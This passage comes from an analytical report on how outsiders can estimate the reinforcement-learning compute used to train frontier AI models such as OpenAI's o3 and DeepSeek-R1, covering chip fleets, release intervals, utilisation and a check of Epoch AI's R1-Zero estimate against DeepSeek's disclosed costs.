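The last figure may be too high. The 10% is a share of R&D compute, and R&D made up only about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so excluding the chips that served customers reduces the result to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That amount also had to cover all of OpenAI's final runs in those months, including the one for o4-mini, released the same day as o3. A cost of $220 million would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark in January 2025 that companies were still working towards spending hundreds of millions on RL, though he could have been wrong about OpenAI.

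But 10% is an average over a year and over many projects, and a company can give one important run far more than that for a few months. OpenAI's fleet in mid-2024 was perhaps 200,000 H100-equivalents, halfway between its year-end totals on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-4.5 would have occupied a fifth to a half of it. If OpenAI had given o3's RL stage the same share, that stage would have used 0.8–2 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure could therefore be above or below 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

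### When did the training really start and finish?

The formula assumes that the developer began the RL run after the previous release and finished it before the next one. For o3 this is plainly wrong. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, 15 days after it released o1, and already had benchmark scores to show. The start of the interval is just as arbitrary, because OpenAI had made a preview version of o1 available on 12 September. The choice of dates changes the result a great deal:

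| Interval | Days | Whole fleet at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 release to o3 announcement | 15 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| o1-preview release to o3 announcement | 99 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| o1 release to o3 release | 132 | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| o1-preview release to o3 release | 216 | 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

All four rows use the fleet at the end of 2024, which somewhat overstates what OpenAI had that autumn. The 15-day row is too short to be a believable upper bound, since OpenAI must have been working on o3 before it shipped o1. The 99-day row is the most sensible choice for the version announced in December. The last row is safer for the version released in April, because OpenAI may have continued training after the announcement.

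Release dates also depend on commercial decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision in early April, and o3 came out less than two weeks later. If OpenAI had kept to the earlier plan, an outsider using the same formula would have measured from the release of o1 to the release of GPT-5 in August. That would have doubled the estimate of the time available, even if OpenAI had trained o3 in exactly the same way.

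A finished model can wait months for release. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, but OpenAI did not release the model until late February 2025. The run also overlapped with work on o1, and the two projects were competing for chips. Someone who assumed that OpenAI trained one model at a time, in order of release, would miss this competition and place GPT-4.5's training after o1's launch.

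Overlapping runs cause less error in an average over several releases than in the estimate for one model. Suppose two teams each take eight months to train a model and take turns to release one every four months. Each run lasts twice as long as the formula assumes but uses half the chips, so the average compute per release is still what the whole fleet can do in four months. The formula is wrong for individual models when the company gives one team more chips than the other.

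A company can also release several models from one training run. If OpenAI continued o3's training from o1's weights, o3's RL compute would include all of o1's, some of it used months before the interval began. This makes little difference for o3, which had ten times o1's RL compute, so o1's RL could be at most a tenth of the total. It would matter more for a series of small updates, each with slightly more RL than the last, because the interval between two updates limits only the RL that the developer added between them.

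### How long do training runs last?

Outsiders can estimate an upper limit on training time from the usual length of training runs, without relying on release dates. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), a study from a mentorship programme run with Epoch AI, collected 95 runs of known length. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days.

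There is also a theoretical argument for why runs should not last much longer. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, T, that has to choose a starting date, S. Starting early gives more hours of training. Starting late gives access to better chips and better methods, whose productivity grows exponentially at a rate g. The developer wants to maximise:

useful training = (T − S) × e^(gS)

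Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g, so the best run length depends only on how fast technology improves. Epoch AI estimates that each year chips become 1.35 times more cost-effective and algorithms 3 times more efficient. The growth rate g is then ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the longest sensible run is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

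The 2023 study found that developers do not behave this way. The average run in its data used a chip two and a half years out of date, and people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that researchers gave little thought to waiting for better hardware. The strictest version of the theory, which also accounted for growing budgets, limited runs to 5.4 months, and the six-month run had already exceeded that. The study still concluded that the looser limits were plausible, because no run in the data had exceeded them.

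If OpenAI had used its whole end-2024 fleet for o3's RL stage, the run could have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP over six months, or 9 × 10^26 over 8.6 months. Not knowing when the run started therefore raises the four-month ceiling by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips the run used.

The limits may not transfer well to RL, since the data come largely from pretraining. A team can stop an RL run, add new tasks and continue from the same weights, so it may be unclear where one run ends and another begins. But RL methods were improving quickly in 2024, which according to the theory favours shorter runs. If RL algorithms had become ten times more efficient in a year instead of three, the longest sensible run would have been 4.6 months.

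Most of the increase in the ceiling since o3 comes from more chips rather than more training time. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models had been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. OpenAI's chip fleet has been growing more than fourfold each year.

### What do the company filings of 2026 add?

Anthropic's IPO filing gives outsiders a much better view of its spending than they had before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the total for the first half of the year. According to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), R&D accounted for most of that total, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

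If R&D took two-thirds, or about $6 billion, it could have paid for 3 billion H100-hours at $2 per hour, which would yield about 10^27 FLOP at 10% utilisation. Under these assumptions, that is the most RL compute that Anthropic's R&D budget could have bought in those six months. If final runs took 10–20% of R&D spending, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, they would have used 1–2 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. That total would include both pretraining and RL for all the models that Anthropic was training.

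The filing also helps check Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet, which came from a rival's memo. A fleet of 1.19 million H100-equivalents provides 5.2 billion hours in half a year. Dividing the $8.945 billion by those hours gives $1.72 per hour. The price would be lower if the fleet grew over the period, as it surely did. Anthropic rents many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's, so a price somewhat below $2 is reasonable. The memo's figure for Anthropic was therefore probably close.

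The upper limit on RL compute is rising fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending, and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that again goes to R&D, it would buy 12.5 billion H100-hours at $2 each, a limit too high to rule out many estimates of RL compute.

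To narrow the estimate, outsiders would need to know what share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's R&D compute goes to final runs. Denain and Wu could work out that share for MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what those models cost to train. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights or sizes, so even with a precise figure for its total spending, outsiders would still lack the cost of its final runs.

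In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly report how they allocate their compute, and it published a first set of its own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives two of them for the week of 13–20 July: safety work took about 6% of R&D compute, and R&D carried out by AI systems took about 12%. These categories are defined by the purpose of the work or who does it, so either could include some RL. If Anthropic also published the share that went to RL runs, outsiders could use the spending in the filing to estimate its RL compute within a factor of a few.

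## How is RL compute calculated from generated tokens and chip speed?

Chip counts and release dates put an upper limit on how much RL a company did. Outsiders can estimate the actual amount by counting tokens, because the arithmetic for each token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for that token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks ("experts"), so its active parameters are a small part of the total.

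### Counting the arithmetic

The basic formula multiplies four numbers:

RL compute in FLOP = rollouts × average length in tokens × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Generating a token takes a forward pass, in which the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a sum. That is 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on the token also requires a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, therefore counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for inference and 6 for training.

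RL involves both generation and training. The generators run a forward pass to write the rollout, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The trainers then normally run a fresh forward pass before the backward pass, because the backward pass requires intermediate values that the generators did not keep. This adds 6 FLOP, for a total of 8. Some estimators use 6, which counts only one forward and one backward pass, as if the trainers could reuse the generators' work. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* treats 6 as the normal figure but uses 8 for R1, because that model's attention mechanism makes generation unusually compute-intensive. Using 6 instead of 8 lowers an estimate by a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

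Suppose a developer runs 50 million rollouts, averaging 20,000 tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters:

1. The rollouts contain 50 million × 20,000 = 10^12 tokens.
2. Generating them takes 10^12 × 10^11 × 2 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
3. Training on them takes 10^12 × 10^11 × 6 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.
4. The total is 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took.

The multiplier of 8 per generated token applies when developers train on every rollout exactly once. It rises to 14 if they train on each rollout twice, and falls to 5 if they discard half the rollouts before training.

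The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. According to Epoch AI, it takes as much compute as the parameters do at about 50,000 tokens of earlier text in Meta's Llama 3 70B, and at only about 5,000 in DeepSeek-V3. The average token in a 20,000-token rollout has 10,000 tokens before it, so attention would add about 20% to the total for a model like Llama 3 70B. For rollouts of 200,000 tokens, it would triple the total.

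Rollouts that use tools require additional compute because the model has to process whatever the tools return. An estimate that counts only the tokens the model generates will miss this compute. The model may also process the same text more than once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes an RL system in which the generators reprocess all the earlier text of a rollout when new weights have arrived since its last turn.

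### From tokens to chip-hours

At 5% utilisation, the example's 8 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 4.5 million H100-hours, which cost $9 million at $2 per hour. It takes about 1.1 million hours ($2.2 million) at 20% utilisation and 22 million hours ($44 million) at 1%.

Another route starts from throughput, the number of tokens that a chip generates per second:

GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600) + GPU-hours for training

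The advantage of this method is that people measure throughput directly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that tests many combinations of chips and software, including on work like a coding agent's. The training term still needs a utilisation figure. The table shows the speeds that would give the three totals above.

| Tokens per second per chip | Utilisation in training | H100-hours to generate | H100-hours to train | Total | Overall utilisation |
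|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 0.56 million | 0.56 million | 1.1 million | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 million | 1.7 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 14 million | 8.3 million | 22 million | 1% |

In the middle row, generation takes a quarter of the arithmetic but more than 60% of the chip time. That split is realistic, since *TAILROLL* (2026), a study of rollout scheduling, found that rollouts took 50–76% of the time for each training step.

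### Why RL uses chips poorly

A chip has to read a weight from memory before it can calculate with it, and reading is slow. Each second, Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, can perform about 10^15 operations but read only 4.8 × 10^12 bytes. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 200 operations for every byte it reads. Generating one token for one rollout takes only 2 operations per weight, and a weight usually occupies one or two bytes. The chips that generate rollouts therefore work on many at once, so that each weight they read is used for all of them.

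Memory limits how many rollouts a developer can process together. A comment under the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* estimates that chips running a large mixture-of-experts model would need 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at a time to stay busy, because each token goes to only a few experts. Pretraining easily provides that many, since the chips can process all the tokens of a document together. An unfinished rollout provides only its newest token, or about eight with speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. Each rollout also needs perhaps 10 gigabytes of memory for data about its earlier tokens, and a server with eight H200s has only 1,100 gigabytes.

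The commenter's more practical set-up runs 200 rollouts on 32 H200s. With speculative decoding, each rollout generates 40 tokens per second. This works out to 250 tokens per second per chip and 12% utilisation, compared with about 40% in pretraining.

Monitoring software can report a chip as busy while it is waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the "GPU utilisation" shown in such software may stay high while the share of rated arithmetic speed that the chip achieves drops. If a developer reports that its chips were 95% utilised during RL, that may not be the right figure to use in the FLOP formula.

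The next loss comes from waiting for the longest rollouts. In the simplest set-up, training cannot start until every rollout in the batch has finished. *BatchGen* (2026) describes batches of 256 rollouts on 16 GPUs in which the last few took 30–80% of the generation time while most chips sat idle. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) measured the loss over whole runs, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four to eight GPUs. Idle chips accounted for 13–30% of all GPU time. Shrinking batches wasted another 2.5–9.8%, because the chips still working generated tokens for fewer rollouts each time they read the weights.

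Many developers now train asynchronously, as Khatri and colleagues did, so the generators keep producing rollouts while the trainers update the model. Reflection had good reason to do this for Beam, because rollout times varied widely. The median rollout took 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour, and one in five updates included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours.

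Asynchronous training reduces the waiting but doesn't end it. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, a SemiAnalysis study, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) ran several open models on coding tasks and found that the trainers spent 30–74% of their time waiting for rollouts. In one run, 192 H200s generated rollouts and 64 trained Qwen3-235B, a model with 22 billion active parameters. The system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones, 60% of the total, once it had a full batch. In a GLM-5 run, 55% of the problems were so easy that every rollout succeeded, so those problems provided no training signal.

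Tools and environments also slow RL training. A model learning to write software has to run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment created for the task. A tool call can stall a rollout for seconds, so the system has to keep other rollouts going while it waits, according to *MCP-Universe RL* (2026). Training can also require many sandboxes. Amazon created 3.1 million for 122 training runs in two weeks, according to *Sandman* (2026). When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once, they exceeded their sandbox account's limits, and some sandboxes took an hour to start.

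Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL utilisation after all these losses, 5–20% and 1–10%. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, at which the invented example would take 2.2 million and 7 million H100-hours respectively.

The Qwen run supports the lower range. Its training chips reached 10.5% utilisation but were only a quarter of the total, so they contributed 2.6% of the whole system's rated speed, or 1.8% if the 10.5% excludes time spent waiting. Generating the rollouts used in training added a third to that arithmetic, so overall utilisation was about 2.5–3.5%, not counting discarded rollouts. A frontier company would probably tune its system better than a team running tests with open-source software.

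Beam is a much larger case, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection used up to 10,496 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over about four weeks, or 7 million chip-hours, with more than 80% of the chips used for generation. The twelve production jobs ran more than 80 million rollouts. Preliminary tests and a later distillation stage bring the total to more than 100 million.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives neither the utilisation for RL nor the average rollout length, but either can be calculated from the other. A model that wrote 50 tokens per second without a pause would produce 36,000 tokens in the median time of 12 minutes. If that were the average length, 80 million rollouts would take 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of what the chips could have done at their rated speed. To reach 5%, the average rollout would have had to be about 190,000 tokens long. The true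 utilisation was probably above 1%, because this calculation leaves out attention and repeated reading, and because Reflection may not have used all the chips for the full four weeks. But it would take very long rollouts to get near the 21% that Beam's pretraining reached in steady running.

### Checks on price, time and tasks

An estimate can be off by a factor of ten and still look plausible, so it helps to check it against facts that weren't used in either method.

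A model's price gives a rough ceiling on the cost of generating tokens. Developers publish what they charge per million output tokens, and unless they sell at a loss, generating those tokens costs them less than that. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) applies this reasoning to Grok 4, which then cost $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the trillion tokens in the example would cost $15 million. The throughput table implies generation costs of $1.1 million, $5.6 million and $28 million, and the $28 million figure, which assumes 20 tokens per second per chip, is above the ceiling. A developer with Grok 4's prices would have to generate tokens faster than that, or be far less efficient in RL than when it serves customers.

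The ceiling is rough because chips serving customers run more efficiently than chips doing RL, which have to wait for the last rollout in a batch. The price also leaves out the trainers' work, but it includes a profit margin. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, thinks the mark-up over compute costs can easily be a factor of three, which would bring the example down from $15 million to $5 million.

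The two sources disagree about what a typical rollout costs. Erdil and colleagues expected rollouts to reach half a million tokens by about mid-2026, at $7.50 each. With 64 rollouts per task, each task would cost $480 per run. Greenblatt guesses $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout, partly because of the mark-up and partly because companies also train on many smaller tasks. The rollouts in the example cost $0.30 each at Grok 4's price. At $7.50 each, 50 million of them would cost $375 million. Erdil and his co-authors work for Mechanize, which sells RL tasks and gains if customers believe compute is too expensive to waste on cheap tasks.

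Time sets another limit. A model writes a rollout one token after another, and each round of RL has to start from weights that the previous rounds have updated. If the trainers wait for every rollout, the run cannot be shorter than:

minimum time = rounds × tokens in the longest rollout ÷ tokens per second for one rollout

Suppose the example's 50 million rollouts come in 10,000 rounds of 5,000. If every rollout is 20,000 tokens long and the model generates 50 tokens per second, each round takes at least 400 seconds and the run takes at least 46 days. At 5% utilisation, the run would need about 4,000 H100s to finish in 46 days. If the longest rollout in each round has 100,000 tokens, the minimum rises to 231 days, longer than the time between the releases of o1-preview and o3.

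More chips would let more rollouts run at once but do little to shorten the wait for each one. The developer could instead use fewer, larger rounds or let the rounds overlap, as Chen and colleagues did in two of their runs by accepting rollouts up to 16 updates out of date. According to the LessWrong comment's estimate, a run with 50,000-token rollouts at 40 tokens per second could fit about 6,400 rounds into three months without overlap. The wall-clock check therefore limits the number of rounds, but it limits RL compute only if the estimator also has some idea of how many rollouts fit into a round.

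The last check is whether the developer could have found enough tasks. In the example, 50 million rollouts could come from 500,000 tasks with 100 rollouts each. According to Chen and colleagues, group sizes are usually 8 or 16, and sometimes 64 for hard tasks. With a group size of 16, each task would come up about six times during the run. Beam's numbers are similar, since Reflection started with several million tasks, kept nearly one million, and ran 80 million rollouts, or about 80 per task.

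The cost of the tasks can matter more than their number. Greenblatt calculates that a billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or ten million at $100. At $100 each, the example's 500,000 tasks would cost $50 million, more than five times the cost of the RL compute at 5% utilisation. But Greenblatt expects companies to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. At that ratio, the developer in the example could spend less than $2 per task, so it would have to generate nearly all of them automatically. Reflection bought some tasks from vendors but found it needed its own automated pipelines to get enough good ones. An estimate that requires tens of millions of expensive, hand-made tasks is probably too high.

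### Which inputs can outsiders observe?

For a closed model, outsiders can observe something about most of the inputs but can't measure any of the important ones directly.

| Input | What outsiders can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | Nothing directly | Tasks, group size and repeats |
| Average length | Tokens that the released model uses on public tasks | Length on the training tasks, averaged over the run |
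| Active parameters | The model's price and speed | The number itself |
| FLOP per parameter per token | The standard values of 6 and 8 | Discarded and reused rollouts, the cost of attention |
| Throughput and utilisation | Rated chip speeds and tests of open models | The developer's mix of chips, software and idle time |

AI companies don't usually publish the number of tokens per rollout, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes, so estimators look at how much the finished model writes. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. The finished model's output can overstate the average rollout length because rollouts often get longer during training. In the GLM-5 run, the number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51. If the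 length grows steadily from 5,000 to 20,000 tokens over a run, using the final length overestimates the total tokens by 60%. Competition problems may also be harder than the average training task.

Price is a poor guide to the number of active parameters. A larger model costs more to run, but companies choose their own margins. When Epoch AI compared o1 and R1 in early 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, although the models had similar benchmark scores. Speed is a slightly better guide, but a developer can make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips or by using speculative decoding.

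The number of rollouts is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose the numbers in the example are an outsider's estimates for a closed model, and could be wrong by a factor of 10 for the number of rollouts, 3 for their length and 3 for the active parameters. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 16, so with an estimate of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 5 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^25. Estimates of chip-hours and cost would be even less certain because they also depend on utilisation. If the developer disclosed only the total tokens generated during RL, the uncertainty about the FLOP would shrink to roughly the factor of 3 for the active parameters.

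## How accurate was the outside estimate for DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek-R1 is one of the few models for which outsiders can compare an estimate of RL compute with the real figure. Soon after the model came out in January 2025, Ege Erdil published a detailed estimate for Epoch AI. In September, DeepSeek disclosed most of the settings and costs that Erdil had to guess. Erdil's cost estimate for the main RL run was about five times too high, and the token count used to calculate it was 50 to 100 times too high. The cost estimate was much closer only because a second large error partly offset the first.

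### Erdil's calculation

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It then trained R1 from the same base, using some of R1-Zero's outputs as examples. Erdil's detailed calculation covers the R1-Zero run and uses the token-counting formula.

Two of the inputs came from charts in DeepSeek's original paper: about 8,000 updates and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per update or the group size, so Erdil took both from earlier DeepSeek work, which had used 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. The calculation then runs as follows:

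1. 8,000 × 1,024 × 64 = 524 million rollouts.
2. At 4,000 tokens each, they contain 2.1 trillion tokens.
3. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
4. If RL used the chips as efficiently as V3's pretraining had, the run takes about 490,000 H800-hours, or $1 million at $2 per hour.

For the last step, Erdil put pretraining's utilisation at 23% of a rated speed of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic.

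Erdil named the number of questions per update as the biggest source of uncertainty and said 512 was also plausible, which would halve the result. The second round of RL, for R1 itself, might have cost as much as the first. Erdil still estimated $1 million for everything between V3 and R1, and thought this was equally likely to be too high or too low.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek's revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Haowei Zhang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Its supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The table below uses DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per H800-hour.

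| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 was trained on the same number for about 80 hours. A Reuters story carried by CTV News gave the $294,000 total but mentioned only the 80 hours, which account for $82,000 of it. The total excludes the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model, as well as preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

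On a strict definition, R1's own RL compute is at most the 41,000 hours in the third row, because R1-Zero was a separate model. But R1 learned from examples that R1-Zero generated, so anyone reproducing R1 the same way would need the compute for both models.

The R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. That makes 512 rollouts per update and 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, one for each update, so the run had 650 rounds of generation. A reader could mistake the paper's figure of 8,192 for the number of rollouts per update.

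The running time supports this reading. If DeepSeek had generated 8,192 new rollouts for every update, it would have had to complete a round every 68 seconds. According to Erdil, DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, even an average rollout of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds.

### Comparing the two sets of figures

The next table compares Erdil's inputs and results with the figures for R1-Zero. The calculated rows use Erdil's values of 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

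| Quantity | Erdil's estimate | R1-Zero | Basis of the R1-Zero figure | Estimate ÷ R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 | Disclosed | 0.8 |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 | Disclosed | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 | Disclosed | 4 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million | Calculated | 98 |
| Average length in tokens | 4,000 | 4,000–8,000 | Assumed | 0.5–1 |
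| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21–43 billion | Calculated | 49–98 |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 0.6–1.3 × 10^22 | Calculated | 48–97 |
| Utilisation, on Erdil's scale | 23% | 1.2–2.3% | Calculated | 10–20 |
| H800-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | Disclosed | 5 |
| Cost | $1 million | $202,000 | Disclosed | 5 |

The average rollout length is the main input that still has to be estimated, because DeepSeek plots it on a chart instead of stating a number. Erdil estimated from the chart in the original paper that rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens and reached about 8,000 by the end. The revised paper covers a longer run. After update 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and rollouts became much longer.

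If the first 8,000 updates averaged 4,000 tokens, the remaining 2,400 would have to average about 21,000 for the overall average to reach 8,000. The true average is therefore probably inside the range. The examples that DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens for mathematics and 7,400 for code, although DeepSeek had filtered out incorrect and badly written responses.

Most of the error in the token count came from the number of rollouts per update. Erdil assumed that DeepSeek generated 65,536 new rollouts for each update. DeepSeek actually generated 8,192 at a time and split them over 16 updates, or 512 per update, so Erdil's figure was 128 times too high. DeepSeek also ran more updates than Erdil assumed, which reduces the overestimate of total rollouts to a factor of 98. Erdil had identified rollouts per update as the weak input, but had allowed for an error of only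 a factor of two.

The second error was in utilisation. Erdil calculated that RL would take about as much chip time as pretraining if its utilisation fell to around 5%, and called such low figures unrealistic. R1-Zero's utilisation was even lower, at 1.2–2.3% on the same scale. It was 1.7–3.5% when measured against the H800's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, as listed in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025).

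These percentages are slightly too low because DeepSeek also ran each rollout through a reference copy of the model, which it used to limit how far the trained model drifted. The extra forward pass raises the 16-bit figures to 2.2–4.4%, which fits the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL but not the higher.

Converting FLOP to chip time partly cancels the two errors, because it involves dividing by utilisation. If the average rollout was 4,000 tokens long, Erdil overestimated the FLOP by a factor of about 97 and the utilisation by a factor of about 20, which makes the GPU-hours too high by a factor of about 5. If the average was 8,000 tokens, the factors are about 48 and 10, and the GPU-hours are still too high by a factor of about 5. Erdil's cost estimate of $1 million for the whole path from V3 to R1 was closer, at 3.4 times the disclosed $294,000.

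Epoch AI's database allows an error of up to a factor of ten for estimates labeled "likely", so a cost estimate that is off by a factor of five would still fit that label. The FLOP estimate was off by more than a factor of 31, the most the database allows for estimates labeled "speculative".

DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and US companies and officials have questioned some of its earlier statements about costs. The error in the token estimate doesn't depend on the disclosed cost, because it follows from the number of updates and rollouts. If DeepSeek had used more chip time than it disclosed, Erdil's cost estimate would be more accurate, but R1-Zero's utilisation would be even lower.

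### Why did the chips generate so few tokens?

DeepSeek's speed when serving customers indicates roughly how fast the same kind of chip can generate text with the same model architecture. DeepSeek's 2025 system overview, *Day 6*, reports that a server with eight H800s generated an average of about 14,800 output tokens per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the equivalent figure of 1,850 tokens per second per chip.

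At that speed, 512 chips running for 198 hours would generate about 675 billion tokens. That is 16 to 32 times the number in R1-Zero's rollouts, but only about a third of Erdil's 2.1 trillion. Once DeepSeek disclosed the chip time, Erdil's token count was no longer credible, because the chips could not have generated that many tokens even if they had run at full serving speed and done no training.

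Averaged over the whole run, R1-Zero generated only about 58–117 tokens per second per chip. The chips also spent time on training and scoring, which explains some of the shortfall but can't explain most of a gap this large. Longer text doesn't obviously explain it either, since the average token DeepSeek served to customers already had about 5,000 tokens before it.

A more likely reason is that each chip had too few rollouts to work on. Each customer request received 20–22 tokens per second, so a chip generating 1,850 tokens per second was serving nearly 90 requests at once. R1-Zero's training spread 8,192 rollouts over 512 chips, so each chip had only 16 at the start of a round, and fewer as the short ones finished. According to DeepSeek's overview, the model needs very large batches because each token goes to only 8 of the 256 experts in each layer.

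Each rollout can run faster in a small batch. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measures this trade-off between the speed each user gets and a chip's total output. DeepSeek had good reason to want fast rollouts, since a round could not finish until its longest rollout did.

The disclosed settings suggest how much that waiting mattered. The 650 rounds took 198 hours, an average of 18 minutes each, including generation, scoring and 16 updates. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout at the 32,768-token limit would take 11 minutes, and one at the later limit of 65,536 would take 22. DeepSeek used speculative decoding to speed up the longest rollouts, so the real times may have been shorter.

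DeepSeek ran generation and training one after the other, and removed each phase's model from the chips' memory before the next phase began. Chips that had finished their rollouts therefore could not start training while they waited.

### Why Erdil's checks missed the errors

Erdil tested the estimate in two ways, and both seemed to support it. The first test compared the estimate with DeepSeek's prices. At V3's original price of $1.10 per million output tokens, 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million, and at the discounted price of $0.30 they would cost $600,000. The estimate of $1 million lay between the two.

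But the price check and the cost estimate both used the same figure of 2 trillion tokens. If Erdil had assumed a hundredth as many rollouts, both results would have fallen by a factor of a hundred and still agreed. The comparison could therefore test whether the assumed cost per token was reasonable for serving customers, but not whether the number of tokens was right.

The price that DeepSeek charged customers per token was also a poor guide to the cost per token in RL, and it was not a ceiling on that cost. Dividing R1-Zero's $202,000 by 21–43 billion tokens gives $4.70–$9.50 per million for generation and training together. Even if generation took only half of the chip time, it cost $2.40–$4.70 per million, which is more than twice V3's original price and more than the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1's output.

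The second test was how long the run took. Erdil multiplied 8,000 updates by 4,000 tokens to get 32 million tokens that the model would have to generate in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, this takes 7 to 8 days, about as long as a cluster of 2,048 H800s would need for the arithmetic. R1-Zero's run lasted just over 8 days. The estimate was close largely by coincidence, because DeepSeek used a quarter as many chips and generated rollouts in 650 rounds instead of 8,000. The sequential calculation also leaves out the number of rollouts in each round, which was Erdil's least accurate input.

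Checking the estimate against the number of questions DeepSeek had would have been more useful if DeepSeek had already published its dataset figures. Erdil's inputs imply 8.2 million questions, counting repeats. The revised paper lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, so the model would have had to go through the whole set about a hundred times, but DeepSeek reports only 1.6 passes.

The disclosed figures don't quite fit together. At 32 questions per update, 10,400 updates would use about 333,000 questions, or about four passes through a set of 80,000. R1-Zero may have had a larger training set than the table lists, or DeepSeek may have counted passes differently. Either way, the discrepancy is small compared with Erdil's hundred passes.

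### What happens to estimates built on the old figure?

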